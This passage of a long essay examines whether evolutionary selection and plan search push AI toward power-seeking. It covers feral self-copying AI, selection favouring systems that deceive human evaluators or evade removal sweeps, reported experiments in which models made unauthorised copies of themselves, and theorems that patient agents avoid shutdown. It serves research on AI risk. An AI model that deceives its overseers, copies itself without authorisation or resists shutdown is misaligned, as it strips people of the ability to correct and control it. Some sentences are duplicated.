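To Hendrycks's point about competition, they reply that markets have made some risky technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the resulting settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer, under strict regulation. Competition favors safe airlines because the customers themselves are at risk. When a product helps its buyer and harms someone else, the market acts more like a breeder who selects hens by their individual egg counts, and their reply then depends on regulators or courts making the seller pay for the harm.

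They also consider an AI that understands how people are selecting it and hides its motives. They argue that an AI would do this only if it already had selfish motives, so deception can't explain where the motives came from. They are right about motives, but Ofria's organisms in Avida evolved to pass his tests falsely without having any motives to hide, because a breeder who deletes whatever fails a test also favours whatever passes it falsely.

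Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selfish and dominant AI systems could well evolve if people lost control of their reproduction and the systems "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money. They add that highly intelligent systems might instead plan their own development, in which case selection would be neither blind nor directed by people.

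### Breeding for cognitive ability

*Evolvable AI*, the April 2026 *PNAS* paper behind Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's warning, makes nearly the same distinction. Its *breeder* scenarios are cases of breeder selection, and its *ecosystem* scenarios are cases of unsupervised selection in an open environment. Tierra is one of its examples of an ecosystem, though a confined one.

Their main objection is that domestication may not last. Farmers have bred animals and plants for traits such as milk yield, which don't affect people's ability to control breeding. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets us control other species. A caption from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research describes traits like milk yield as unlinked to controllability and cognitive ability as linked to it. Selection for a linked trait could slowly erode the breeder's control even as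 every generation does better on the breeder's tests.

The breeders in the fox experiment selected directly and successfully for tameness, which is linked to control, so a breeder need not leave controllability to chance. But a fox can't work out what the gloved hand is for. The objection is strongest for traits that also help a system pass the test, such as cognitive ability.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that greater ability doesn't bring a desire to escape. Developers have made chess programs stronger for decades, and the programs now far surpass human grandmasters but are no harder to control. He thinks a desire for self-preservation or dominance has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. The chess example shows that one kind of ability can grow harmlessly. But it gives little evidence about systems that write code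 and operate computers, because a chess program can only choose moves on a board, however strong it becomes.

Müller and colleagues also object that nobody centrally controls AI reproduction. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone can copy and modify the model. Companies may select for docility, but later users may select for engagement, evasion of filters or offensive capability. Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners produced traditional crops and breeds without a central plan, and their varied tastes led to varied results. A person who selects an AI for harmful purposes is responsible for the harm, much as tobacco companies are for addictive cigarettes.

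This reply is right that many selectors need not produce one selfish type. But that matters less to the victims of a system someone bred to evade controls, because it will evade them whether or not we call the process blind. Dog breeders usually both choose the traits they want and control whether the dogs breed. When anyone can copy a system, people may set every selection criterion and still be unable to stop the copying.

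The two sides disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine for a similar reason. Müller and colleagues think such self-modifying agents are gradually moving towards an ecosystem scenario, while Boudry points out that people chose the benchmarks used to select which agents have offspring. Boudry is right about the system as its designers ran it.

Both sides expect feral AI to be hard to remove, because any imperfect attempt favours copies that survive it. If each sweep deletes 99% of ordinary copies but only half of a rare evasive type, and the survivors multiply at equal rates, each sweep makes the evasive type 50 times as common relative to the rest. Starting from one in a million, it would make up about 11% of the population after three sweeps and 86% after four. A perfect sweep would leave no copies to select, which is why Müller and colleagues want human control of AI reproduction to be complete.

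Boudry expects a long arms race, like the one with computer viruses, instead of a catastrophe, and adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct. In a footnote he mentions one exception, the large animals that our ancestors wiped out, and answers that feral AI would face well-behaved AI systems as well as people. People worried about AI have this exception in mind, because it involves a much more intelligent species. Boudry's answer depends on the well-behaved systems staying ahead of the feral ones.

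A feral system would at least start with the traits its breeders gave it. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay observes that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. Those traits may not last, since *What do we owe feral animals?* describes how feral populations can change over time, roughly reversing domestication.

### The letters of July 2026

In a letter to *PNAS* called "Domesticated, not feral", Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a grave threat but argued that the paper overstated how close it is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) responded on several points in *Reply to Boudry*.

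They began with the precautionary principle, which says that a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. They also argued that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare disasters. If a system fails catastrophically in one use out of a million, 100,000 tests have about a 90% chance of missing the problem.

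Boudry attributed apparent deception in language models to their skill at continuing stories as human authors would. Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives a system leverage over people whether it evolved or came from training, and could help the system gain the ability to replicate with heritable variation. This correction is fair because Boudry's account of where deception comes from doesn't address what it can do.

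On timing, they cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which models exploited weaknesses in host computers to make unauthorised copies. They say this copying is not yet a consequence of evolution. It removes one obstacle, since a system that can't copy itself can't go feral, but it doesn't show that copies are already competing and accumulating changes outside human control. Boudry says that situation is not yet close.

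The precautionary argument supports acting before that happens, but it can't show how near the danger is. Müller and colleagues also treat the agreement between their intuitions and Hendrycks's as a reason for alarm, even though they state in the title of their reply that the threat is too grave to leave to intuition. Boudry supports their proposed safety measures against self-replicating AI, so the practical disagreement is smaller than the tone of the letters suggests.

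Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone says how to measure it. They propose checking whether an AI system can create new instances of itself, whether changes persist in those instances, what produces variation, what selects among the variants, and what outside resources the system can access. They also want developers to keep records of each system's lineage. The question about selection should be split, because their list of selection pressures includes both benchmarks, which people set, and survival, which nobody has to set.

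### Who sets the criterion and who controls the copying

Boudry writes in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a version of his essay published in Quillette, that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. His opponents could accept this claim. Hendrycks thinks competition already sets the selection criterion, whatever developers would prefer. Müller and colleagues think people may lose control of reproduction. Boudry and Friederich think people still control both and can keep doing so.

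Their remedies follow the same pattern. Hendrycks wants companies and countries to cooperate so that competition has less influence on which systems succeed, and the others want to keep reproduction in human hands. If power-seeking came from search in general, these measures would do little good, because developers would still generate candidates and keep the best.

The dispute therefore supports a claim about kinds of selection more than a claim about search itself. Where copying is open and resources are limited, both sides expect selection to favour systems that take what they need, as it did in Tierra. Where people control the copying, the result depends on what they reward, which is why Belyaev's two lines of foxes went in opposite directions. But the hens and quail suggest that breeders also have to count the harm an animal does to others, and Ofria's organisms show that breeders need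 a test that candidates cannot pass without having the trait being tested for.

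## Theory on whether natural selection is an optimizer

Hendrycks and his critics disagree about who will control the copying of AI systems, but they agree that selection favours whatever leaves the most copies. The argument from evolution to AI usually goes further and treats natural selection as an optimizer. It holds that evolution is a powerful optimizer and produced creatures that seize power, so other powerful optimizers will probably produce power-seekers too. Evolutionary theorists have argued for almost a century about whether selection is an optimizer. According to Birch's *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, ecologists often take for granted that selection maximizes fitness, while most population geneticists doubt that anyone can justify the assumption.

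### The Price equation and Fisher's theorem

In 1970 George Price published an equation that separates the effect of selection on a population from everything else that changes it. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives a version for organisms that reproduce without sex. Suppose that type $n$ makes up a share $x_n$ of the population and that each of its members leaves $f_n$ offspring on average, which is its fitness. The average fitness of the population is $\bar f=\sum_n x_n f_n$. Let $z_n$ be any trait we can measure, such as body length, $\bar z$ its average in the population, and $z'_n$ its average among the offspring of type $n$. The change in $\bar z$ over one generation is then

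$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(f,z)}{\bar f}+\sum_n\frac{x_n f_n}{\bar f}\,(z'_n-z_n).$$

The covariance, $\operatorname{Cov}(f,z)$, measures selection and is positive when types with more of the trait leave more offspring. The sum measures differences between parents and their offspring, weighting each type by $x_n f_n/\bar f$, the share of all offspring that the type produces. Because the equation is true by definition, we can use it to account for changes in a trait but not to predict which traits will spread.

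Now let the trait be fitness itself. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, $\operatorname{Var}(f)$, a measure of how much individuals differ in fitness, and the equation becomes

$$\Delta\bar f=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{\bar f}+\sum_n\frac{x_n f_n}{\bar f}\,(f'_n-f_n),$$

where $f'_n$ is the average fitness of type $n$'s offspring. If offspring always have the same fitness as their parents, the sum is zero. A variance cannot be negative, so average fitness then rises until everyone has the highest fitness that was present at the start. This is a simple version of the "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. For the two types of microbe that leave 1.1 and 1.0 copies, average fitness starts at 1.001. It rises by only 0.0001 in the first generation and by about 0.0024 per generation when the types are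 equally common, and it levels off at 1.1.

The result holds only if copying is exact and each type's fitness stays the same regardless of changes in the environment or the mix of other types. Sexual reproduction adds further conditions, which Bourrat (2020) lists for the standard textbook model in *Adaptation, Local Frequency-Dependent and Global Frequency-Independent Selection*: fitness depends on one gene, mating is random, selection acts only through survival, and each combination of gene versions has a constant fitness. If any one of these conditions fails, average fitness may fall. In 1964 the statistician Patrick Moran built a two-gene model in which selection lowers average fitness because sex breaks up the gene combinations that made the parents successful.

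Fisher's own theorem is more general, but it concerns a more limited quantity. Let $P_i$ be the frequency of version $i$ of a gene and $P'_i$ its frequency in the next generation. Let $\beta_i$ be the *average effect* of that version, meaning the amount one copy contributes to its carrier's fitness in the additive formula that best fits the population. For one gene that each individual carries in two copies, Birch gives the theorem as

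$$2\sum_i (P'_i-P_i)\,\beta_i=\frac{\sigma_A^2}{\bar W}.$$

Here $\bar W$ is the average fitness and $\sigma_A^2$ is the additive genetic variance, the part of the variation in fitness explained by the average effects. The left side is the change in average fitness that would occur if the gene frequencies changed but every average effect $\beta_i$ stayed constant. In real populations the average effects usually change too. Frank (2011), in *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem*, says that essentially everyone took the theorem to describe how populations change in the long run, until Price in 1972 and Warren Ewens in 1989 worked out what Fisher had meant.

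Some theorists still read the left side as selection's own contribution, which other influences can hide. Birch rejects this because selection changes gene frequencies, which often determine the average effects. The philosopher Samir Okasha has suggested limiting the claim to selection in a constant environment. But then an organism's other genes have to count as part of the environment, and selection changes those whenever it acts, so the claim holds only in the simple cases where nobody disputed it.

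*The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) illustrates how little the theorem guarantees. If we measure fitness relative to the population's average, the mean is always 1. Any gain from selection therefore comes with an equal loss from the changed environment.

### How average fitness can fall

When mutation is frequent, offspring are often worse than their parents. Harris models a type of organism as a point in a space with $d$ dimensions, where fitness is highest at a peak and declines around it. If $f_{\max}$ is the height of the peak and $\nu$ is the variance of the mutations divided by the squared width of the peak, a population around the peak settles down to multiply each generation by

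$$\lambda=f_{\max}\left(\frac{2}{2+\nu+\sqrt{\nu^2+4\nu}}\right)^{d/2}.$$

In two dimensions, a population that starts at the top of a tall, narrow peak ($f_{\max}=2$, $\nu=1$) has an average fitness of 2, but mutations keep moving its descendants off the top and the average drops to 0.76. On a lower, broader peak ($f_{\max}=1.5$, $\nu=0.01$), the average settles at 1.36, so the population there outcompetes the first. Biologists call this the "survival of the flattest", and Harris cites experiments with viruses that support it. For the same reason, an elaborate way of controlling a host could lose to a cruder one if most mutations break the elaborate one. Qiu and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for why evolution strategies avoided nonsense answers that reinforcement learning found.

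In this case, the population that grows fastest, counting its mutants, still wins, so that growth rate increases. Competition between individuals can prevent even this increase.

Suppose individuals meet in random pairs and leave as many copies as they score. Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If a share $p$ of the population cooperates, a cooperator averages $3p$ and a defector averages $5p+(1-p)=1+4p$. The defector is ahead by $1+p$, which is positive whatever $p$ is, so defection always spreads. The average score of the whole population is

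$$p\cdot 3p+(1-p)(1+4p)=1+3p-p^2,$$

which is 3 when everyone cooperates and 1 when nobody does. If defectors start at 1%, they are in the majority after nine generations and above 99% after 13. The average falls in every generation, and it ends at the lowest value it can have.

The equation for average fitness shows where the loss comes from. When the two types are equally common, cooperators score 1.5 and defectors 3, for an average of 2.25. The variance is 0.5625, so the selection term is 0.5625/2.25, or +0.25. In the next generation, the share of cooperators falls from half to a third, so everyone meets more defectors. Cooperators now score 1 and defectors 2.33, and the sum in the equation comes to −0.61. The average drops by 0.36, to 1.89. Selection favoured the fitter type, as Fisher's theorem requires, but the resulting increase in defectors made both types less fit.

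Grabbing wins here even though nothing is maximized for the population. Tall tree trunks are a real example. Each defector still makes the best reply to what the others are doing, which Birch considers a meaningful form of maximization by individuals.

Selection can favor grabbing resources without making it universal. In a game that Bourrat describes, "hawks" fight over food and "doves" share it or flee. Suppose the food is worth 4 points and a fight takes away 8, split between the two fighters. Two doves get 2 each, a hawk takes all 4 from a dove, and two hawks have a net loss of 2 each. Hawks spread through a population of doves only until they make up half of it, because beyond that they meet each other so often that they do worse than doves. By then the average payoff has fallen from 2 to 1.

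Whether selection raises average fitness also depends on who interacts with whom. If individuals in the cooperation game are paired with their own type more than half the time, and at random otherwise, cooperators do better at every frequency and average fitness rises. Competition between groups can have a similar effect. In *Samir Okasha on the Philosophy of Agency and Evolution*, an interview with Carroll, Okasha explains that a group of altruists tends to outcompete a group of selfish individuals, even though a selfish individual tends to outcompete the altruists in its own group. Early models assumed that individuals turn over much faster than groups, so selfish individuals usually won. Okasha adds that the idea that selection acts at several levels at once now has enthusiastic advocates.

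Selection can even drive a population extinct, which theorists call *evolutionary suicide*. If every score in the cooperation game is halved, cooperators among themselves leave 1.5 copies each and defectors among themselves leave 0.5. The same type still spreads, because the ratio between the scores is unchanged. Once defectors exceed about 62%, the population begins to shrink, and after 20 generations a million defectors dwindle to about one. Selection never reverses, because a cooperator never leaves more copies than a defector.

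Some real cheats, such as those in yeast, stop spreading before this happens. But in 2003 Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer reported experiments with *Myxococcus*, a bacterium that cooperates to form spores when it starves. In some of them, cheats spread until the population died out. It is hard to know how often this happens in nature, because populations that have died out can't be observed.

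### Organisms and "Mother Nature" as agents

Biologists often write as if natural selection had aims, even though it can lower a population's average fitness, shrink the population and drive it extinct. To explain why, Okasha first separates two habits of speech, according to Wilson's *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, a review of Okasha's book of the same name. One treats an organism as an agent, as in the statement that a cactus grows spines to protect itself. The other treats natural selection itself as an agent. Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, gives the popular form of the second habit, in which "Mother Nature" chooses the best traits and discards the worst. Okasha thinks the first habit is often justified and the second often misleads.

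The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that there are reasons no one has represented, which he calls free-floating rationales. For example, a newly hatched cuckoo, still blind, pushes its host's eggs out of the nest. The reason is that it will then get all the food its foster parents bring. Neither the chick nor natural selection represents this reason. But chicks that pushed the eggs out left more descendants *because* they got more food, so the reason explains the behaviour even if nobody ever works it out.

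Dennett's account fits the parasites in Tierra and the fungus that infects ants. It makes clear how there can be a reason to take control without anyone having that reason, and it doesn't require selection to have an overall aim. In the cooperation game, there is a reason for each individual to defect but none for the population to go from 3 to 1.

Alan Grafen made the best-known attempt to show that the organism-as-agent is more than a metaphor. In *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging*, he seeks a precise match between the mathematics of gene frequencies and the mathematics of an individual choosing the best option. In Birch's summary, the resulting proofs give each organism a set of feasible forms or behaviours, scored by expected fitness. They show that every organism has the best available option if and only if no differences in fitness remain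 for selection to act on and no feasible alternative would spread if it appeared. The original proofs assume no mutation, no selfish genes, the same environment for all organisms, and no effect of one individual's behaviour on another's fitness. Grafen later allowed for social behaviour by replacing fitness with *inclusive fitness*, which also counts effects on relatives.

Birch accepts Grafen's proofs but denies they show that selection produces the best organisms. If everyone in a population carries one copy each of gene versions A and B, and this is the best possible combination, then nobody differs in fitness and no alternative would do better, so Grafen's conditions are met. But after one round of random mating, only half the offspring have the combination, and the rest are less fit. Selection can also run in a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors, where each type spreads at the expense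 of the one before it and nothing improves. An agent that chose this way would prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, which is a good reason not to describe the process as choosing.

In *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, Gardner (2019) replies to Okasha that Fisher's theorem identifies the agent (the organism) and its goal (fitness), and that critics are wrong to expect it to predict perfect adaptation. Gardner treats the agent as an idealization, like the point mass in physics, and argues that biologists who think of organisms as agents come up with better hypotheses. Birch's objections don't refute this modest claim, but the concept's usefulness for generating hypotheses is not evidence that organisms want anything.

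 Birch's objections leave this modest claim standing, but a useful way of generating hypotheses is no evidence that the organism wants anything.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks it is risky to describe evolved things as agents, and calls the habit "Darwinian paranoia". *Agential thinking* reports Dennett's retort that Godfrey-Smith offers neither illuminating examples nor an extended argument. Power-seeking provides an example of the risk, because someone who hears that a hyper-parasite in Tierra "seeks" processor time may expect it to try another route when the usual one fails, but it cannot. Okasha's grounds for describing something as an agent are goal-directed behaviour, flexible behaviour and evolved adaptations, and Tierra's parasites have at most the adaptations.

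Okasha also requires what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that an organism's traits must have evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, its fitness. Selfish genes such as Segregation Distorter violate this requirement. Wilson objects that hardly any organism would meet a strict version of it, and that people have conflicting purposes too, so unity is probably a matter of degree.

The case for treating "Mother Nature" as an agent is weaker, because selection climbs towards higher average fitness only under particular conditions. *Wright's Adaptive Landscape, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem*, a chapter of Okasha's book, adds that even then it doesn't usually take the steepest route. Bourrat offers a partial defence, arguing that although a type's success within one population may depend on its neighbours, these local effects average out across a very large number of populations,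 so selection can again raise average fitness. This may help to explain why eyes and wings exist, but average fitness can still fall in any single population, as it did in the example of the cooperators.

### Harris's model of AI systems that design their successors

An AI system could design a successor very different from itself, so Harris replaces random mutation with a branching tree of programs. Each program $m$ proposes a successor $n$ with probability $Q_{nm}$, and no lineage returns to an earlier program. People control fitness by deciding how much computing power each program's descendants get. Harris treats the choice of successor as a mechanical property of the program, so the model needs no assumption about what AI systems want.

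Fitness need not rise in this model. If each program can propose only one successor, and each successor is worse than the last, fitness can fall to zero. Long-run success depends on the growth of a whole lineage. Suppose program A has fitness 3 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while program B has fitness 1 but all its descendants have fitness 2. After one generation, A's lineage is three times the size of B's. After three generations, B's lineage is ahead by 4 to 3, and it keeps doubling each generation while A's stays the same size.

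Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed probability, $\eta$, of producing a "locked" copy that only ever copies itself. Locking prevents the population from losing a good design, so the best designs found so far keep multiplying while worse ones fall behind. A weaker condition requires only that each program have probability $\eta$ of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. This guarantees only a minimum for long-run growth, and average fitness can keep going up and down. If fitness has no upper limit, programs with very low fitness can keep making up a large part of the population even with locking.

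Harris then supposes that people judge the programs and can be swayed by deception. A program's fitness is $f_C+f_D$, where $f_C$ comes from real capability and $f_D$ from deceiving the evaluators. If locking holds, fitness has an upper limit, and the two qualities are inherited independently, then the population's capability and deceptiveness both rise to their highest reachable values.

The result depends largely on the assumption that capability and deception are independent. Suppose instead that a program has ten units of effort to divide between them, and that each unit adds 1 to fitness if it goes into capability and 2 if it goes into deception. The fittest program then puts everything into deception, or everything into capability if the numbers are reversed. The model therefore shows that selection will favour deception when it is advantageous, but not how often that is the case.

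Harris suggests basing reproduction on automated tests of performance, which would remove the reward for deceiving human judges but not for exploiting the tests. Ofria's organisms in Avida are a reason for caution, because they evolved to pass an automated test falsely. The model also leaves out communication between AI systems, merging of code, and how the systems respond to what people do, all of which could matter a lot.

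### What is left of the premise

Natural selection reliably makes a type more common when that type leaves more copies than its current rivals under current conditions. This is much narrower than optimizing, but it is enough to produce defectors, hawks and parasites. The theory therefore supports the claim that control-seeking outcomes don't require desire. They also don't require a process that improves anything overall.

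The same result weakens the inference from evolution to optimizers in general. A genetic algorithm with a fixed score is much closer to a true optimizer than natural selection is. Its candidates usually can't lower each other's scores, and some versions copy the best candidate unchanged into every generation, which resembles Harris's locking. If optimization were the source of power-seeking, these searches should have produced more of it than Tierra did. They mostly produced scoring exploits that controlled nothing, and the few designs that affected rivals came from contests.

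The guard puzzle is an exception, but in that case a language model proposed the attack. For searches without a language model, competition over something scarce fits the evidence better than optimization itself does.

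## Theory on whether successful plans tend to involve power

Competition explains most of the power-seeking in evolved systems, but plans don't have to compete to reproduce. A search finds a plan that reaches a requested goal, and the danger comes from carrying it out. The claim that successful plans tend to involve power therefore needs an argument that doesn't rely on natural selection.

### Bensinger's random plan

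Bensinger (2023), in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, imagines drawing a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write in some formal language, with shorter plans more likely to be drawn. We know only that the plan would achieve some technological goal far beyond present human ability, such as fast whole-brain emulation, which means running a working copy of a human brain on a computer. He expects that pressing a button to carry out the plan would very probably kill everyone.

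Bensinger argues that achieving a goal this hard usually takes enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. The plan is also more likely to succeed if it includes steps that gather resources and remove threats. People are a possible threat because we might build a rival system, and we depend on air, water and sunlight that could serve the plan instead. These reasons apply no matter who wrote the plan, so he places the danger in the task itself rather than in any agent. He accepts that some successful plans would be safe but thinks the vast majority would not.

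Bensinger argues that machine learning is on track to produce something more like a random plan than like the plans of a civilization of human geniuses, though he admits in a footnote that neither is a particularly good approximation. He thinks we feel safe around plans because the ones we know are either weak or made by humans, and he expects that AI plans will eventually be neither.

The preference for short plans strongly affects whether the plan drawn is dangerous. The usual way to weight by length is to halve a plan's chance for every extra bit, so a plan 20 bits shorter than another is about a million times as likely. The draw will nearly always be dangerous if it takes 20 extra bits to say "and don't hurt anyone", and nearly always safe if it takes 20 extra bits to describe how to seize the world's power stations. Bensinger's reasons mostly concern what makes a plan succeed, and they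 don't settle which of these is true. A defender could answer that the shortest successful plan is probably a small program that searches for everything else it needs, like the paperclip script in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, but then the danger depends on how that program searches.

In a related objection, a reader commenting on Bensinger's essay distinguishes a preference for short plans from a preference for simple models that generate plans. The reader thinks the second preference matters more for whether an AI thinks like a person.

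### Turner's reply

Alex Turner, who wrote his doctoral thesis on instrumental convergence, replied in January 2026 that Bensinger was making a different claim. Instrumental convergence is the claim that most *goals* favour similar actions, such as gaining power. Bensinger claims that most *plans* that achieve a given hard goal are dangerous, which Turner calls *success-conditioned convergence*. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other.

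Turner's main objection is that the world determines which plans would work but not which one a system picks. He imagines standing in a hallway with bananas behind a one-way door at one end and apples behind a one-way door at the other. He has only a few minutes, so he can't get both fruits, whatever his character, but which one he gets depends on him. Predicting what an AI will do likewise requires some assumption about how it chooses among plans. Turner calls this its "psychology", meaning anything that affects how it works out its next action.

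Suppose there are only two kinds of plan for reaching some goal. Safe plans have a 90% chance of success, and plans that first take over the power grid have a 99% chance. A system that always picks the plan most likely to succeed will take over the grid. A system that rules out harmful plans will accept a 90% chance, and Turner calls the loss of nine percentage points the *alignment tax*. Bensinger's procedure instead draws plans at random and keeps one that succeeds. If the two kinds of plan are equally common, it picks a takeover plan about 52% of the time. If takeover plans are a thousand times as common, it picks one 99.9% of the time, even though each kind of plan is as likely to succeed as before.

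Turner accepts that some tasks, such as torturing everyone forever, are dangerous no matter who attempts them, because there is no safe way to do them. But Bensinger doesn't claim that whole-brain emulation is such a task.

The experiments with random code support Turner's general point. Knierim and colleagues found copiers 64 times as often when half the random bytes were instructions as when all byte values were equally likely, although the possible strings were the same. So "most strings don't copy themselves" is too vague to use for prediction until we know how the strings are drawn, and the same is true of "most successful plans are dangerous".

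### The comparison with gas particles

The strongest response came from a commenter on Turner's reply, who compared plans with gas particles. Two equal containers are joined by an open sliding door. When somebody shuts the door, the particles are split about evenly. Even with only 100 particles, the chance of finding 90 or more on the left is about $1.5\times10^{-17}$. In principle, a device could track the particles and move the door fast enough to let them through in only one direction. But people who shut doors don't have such devices, so "nearly all arrangements are close to even" is a good explanation of what they find.

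The commenter thinks that "most programs that produce whole-brain emulation also kill everyone" might, if true, explain an AI disaster equally well. A safer way of choosing plans may be possible, just as the device is, even if nobody would actually use it. The commenter claims only that Turner hasn't shown that the comparison fails. Turner answered that even then it would be wrong to blame only the set of programs and not the way we draw from it.

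The commenter is right that the mere possibility of a safer method refutes very little. But counting arrangements works for gases because collisions keep mixing the particles, which makes every arrangement about equally likely whatever the person at the door intends. For the comparison to hold, AI training would need to mix plans in a similar way.

Evidence from much simpler searches is mixed. Counting the successful answers explains well why Watson and Ficici's robots often reached a light by spinning, since a huge range of settings made them spin. But it could not have predicted that, in Qiu and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning would exploit a loophole and evolution strategies would not.

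Language models also draw on human writing, which makes some plans much more likely than others. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, tested an example of Stuart Russell's in which an AI told to cure cancer quickly gives everybody tumours to speed up its trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o what it would do as a superintelligent computer with this aim, and it listed sensible strategies and rejected giving people tumours. This was one conversation with a model that Thorstad called far from the best, and a model that rejects a plan in conversation might still carry it out. Still, the answer suggests that these models don't pick evenly among all the plans that would work.

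Turner does not rule out the more modest claim that training a system hard for success will *by default* make it choose dangerous plans, partly because there are so many of them. Experiments could test this claim because it is about what training does. The gas comparison depends on something close to it.

### Two doors

The best-known mathematical results on power-seeking are about the share of goals for which seeking power is optimal, rather than the share of successful plans that involve power. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. One leads only to outcome A, and the other leads to a hub from which the agent can reach outcome B, C or D. If the agent cares only about where it ends up, and each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best one, the hub is the right choice three times in four.

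The theorems reach this kind of result by counting rearrangements. There are 24 ways to assign the values 4, 3, 2 and 1 to the four outcomes, and A gets the highest value in six of them. Swapping A's value with B's, C's or D's in each of those six gives the other 18 assignments, and in all of these the hub is best.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove a general version for agents that move between a finite number of states and collect a reward in each. Suppose the options that follow one action include a copy of those that follow another. Then, under certain conditions, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the action with more options as favour the other. They define the power of a state $s$ as

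$$\text{Power}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[V^*_R(s)-R(s)\bigr].$$

Here $R(s)$ is the reward in that state, and $V^*_R(s)$ is the total reward from then on if the agent acts as well as possible. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, measures patience, since a reward one step later counts $\gamma$ times as much. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for already being there, and the fraction keeps the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

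Suppose the agent stays forever in whichever outcome it reaches, and each reward is a separate random number between 0 and 1. Then A has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. The hub has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three such numbers.

Being switched off resembles A because it is a single state that the agent can't leave. Turner and colleagues conclude that for most rearrangements of the rewards, a patient enough agent does best by avoiding shutdown. The agent must be patient because one that considers only the next room is as likely to prefer A as the hub.

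Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption that the agent chooses the best option. They need only a procedure that is *retargetable*, meaning that changing some setting can redirect its choice. Let $\theta$ be the setting, such as the list of values for the four outcomes, and let $p(\text{hub}\mid\theta)$ be the probability that the procedure picks an outcome beyond the hub. If every setting that leads to A has $n$ rearrangements of its own that lead to the hub, then

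$$\#\{\theta: p(\text{hub}\mid\theta)>p(A\mid\theta)\}\;\ge\; n\cdot\#\{\theta: p(\text{hub}\mid\theta)<p(A\mid\theta)\},$$

where $\#$ counts the rearrangements of any given setting. In the building with two doors, $n$ is 3.

Very simple procedures can pass this test. Turner and Tadepalli use the game Pac-Man, where one turn leads to a deadly ghost and the other to a cherry or an apple. One of their procedures reads a number from one to six and goes to the ghost only if the number is one. Another picks an outcome at random. A "stubborn" procedure that always goes to the ghost fails, because no setting can change its choice.

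Even the random procedure's chance of going through the hub depends on what it picks. It goes through the hub three times in four if it picks one of the building's four outcomes, but only half the time if it picks a door. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a random destination.

They treat retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of what the process produces. The process needs no desires. A genetic algorithm counts as retargetable if changing its scoring criterion shifts its winners from one outcome to another in the required way. This is probably the best theoretical support for the idea that a search without desires can tend towards power. But the tendency appears only across many different criteria. If the criterion always favours A, the hub is never the right choice,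 however many rooms it leads to.

### One criterion or many

Turner and colleagues mention convergent evolution, such as the repeated evolution of flight, as a relative of their own results. The resemblance is limited because their theorems compare many criteria within one environment, whereas natural selection has acted on different organisms in a huge number of environments by the same criterion, leaving more copies. Biology therefore can't show that many different goals lead to power.

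The environment changes what reproduction rewards, as a defender might reply. A tall trunk helps a tree in a crowded forest but would be useless to a tapeworm, so moving between environments does rearrange which outcomes are best. This helps to explain why lineages differ so much in how many resources they take. But the rearrangement is far from even. Every copy of an organism is made of matter and takes energy to build, so selection never favours a lineage that permanently does without either. The theorems also count goals such as staying in one room forever, which would not sustain a lineage. Biology therefore probably makes resources look useful for a larger share of goals than they are.

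Experiments with genetic algorithms do vary the selection criterion, but in most of them candidates can't gain anything early in a test that would give them more options later. In those tests, changing the criterion can't show whether selection tends to favor having more options. The scarcity of power-seeking in these experiments is therefore weak evidence against a general tendency toward it, just as its abundance in biology is weak evidence for one.

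A direct test would combine the two. Researchers would put candidates in one environment where they could acquire extra memory or processor time early and use it later. They would draw several hundred scoring functions by a rule fixed in advance, run a search for each, and count how many winners acquired the extra resources. The result would depend heavily on that rule, for the reason Turner gave about plans. Sampling from scoring functions that people actually use would give better evidence about real engineering than sampling evenly from all possible ones.

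### How much the theorems predict

Thorstad's Dreamland example shows how much the count of outcomes depends on how we divide them up. Suppose that, in the two-door example, we replace A with ten harmless rooms in which an AI counts sheep in slightly different ways. A's door is now the right choice ten times in 13. If the number of outcomes determined what AI systems do, we could make them safe by adding harmless rooms.

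The natural reply is that a sensible agent would value all ten rooms about equally, so they should count as one. Thorstad is very sympathetic to this reply but points out that giving it means abandoning the counting argument. The agent might also value the rooms beyond the hub equally. If B, C and D always have the same value as each other, the hub is the right choice only half the time, even though it leads to three rooms.

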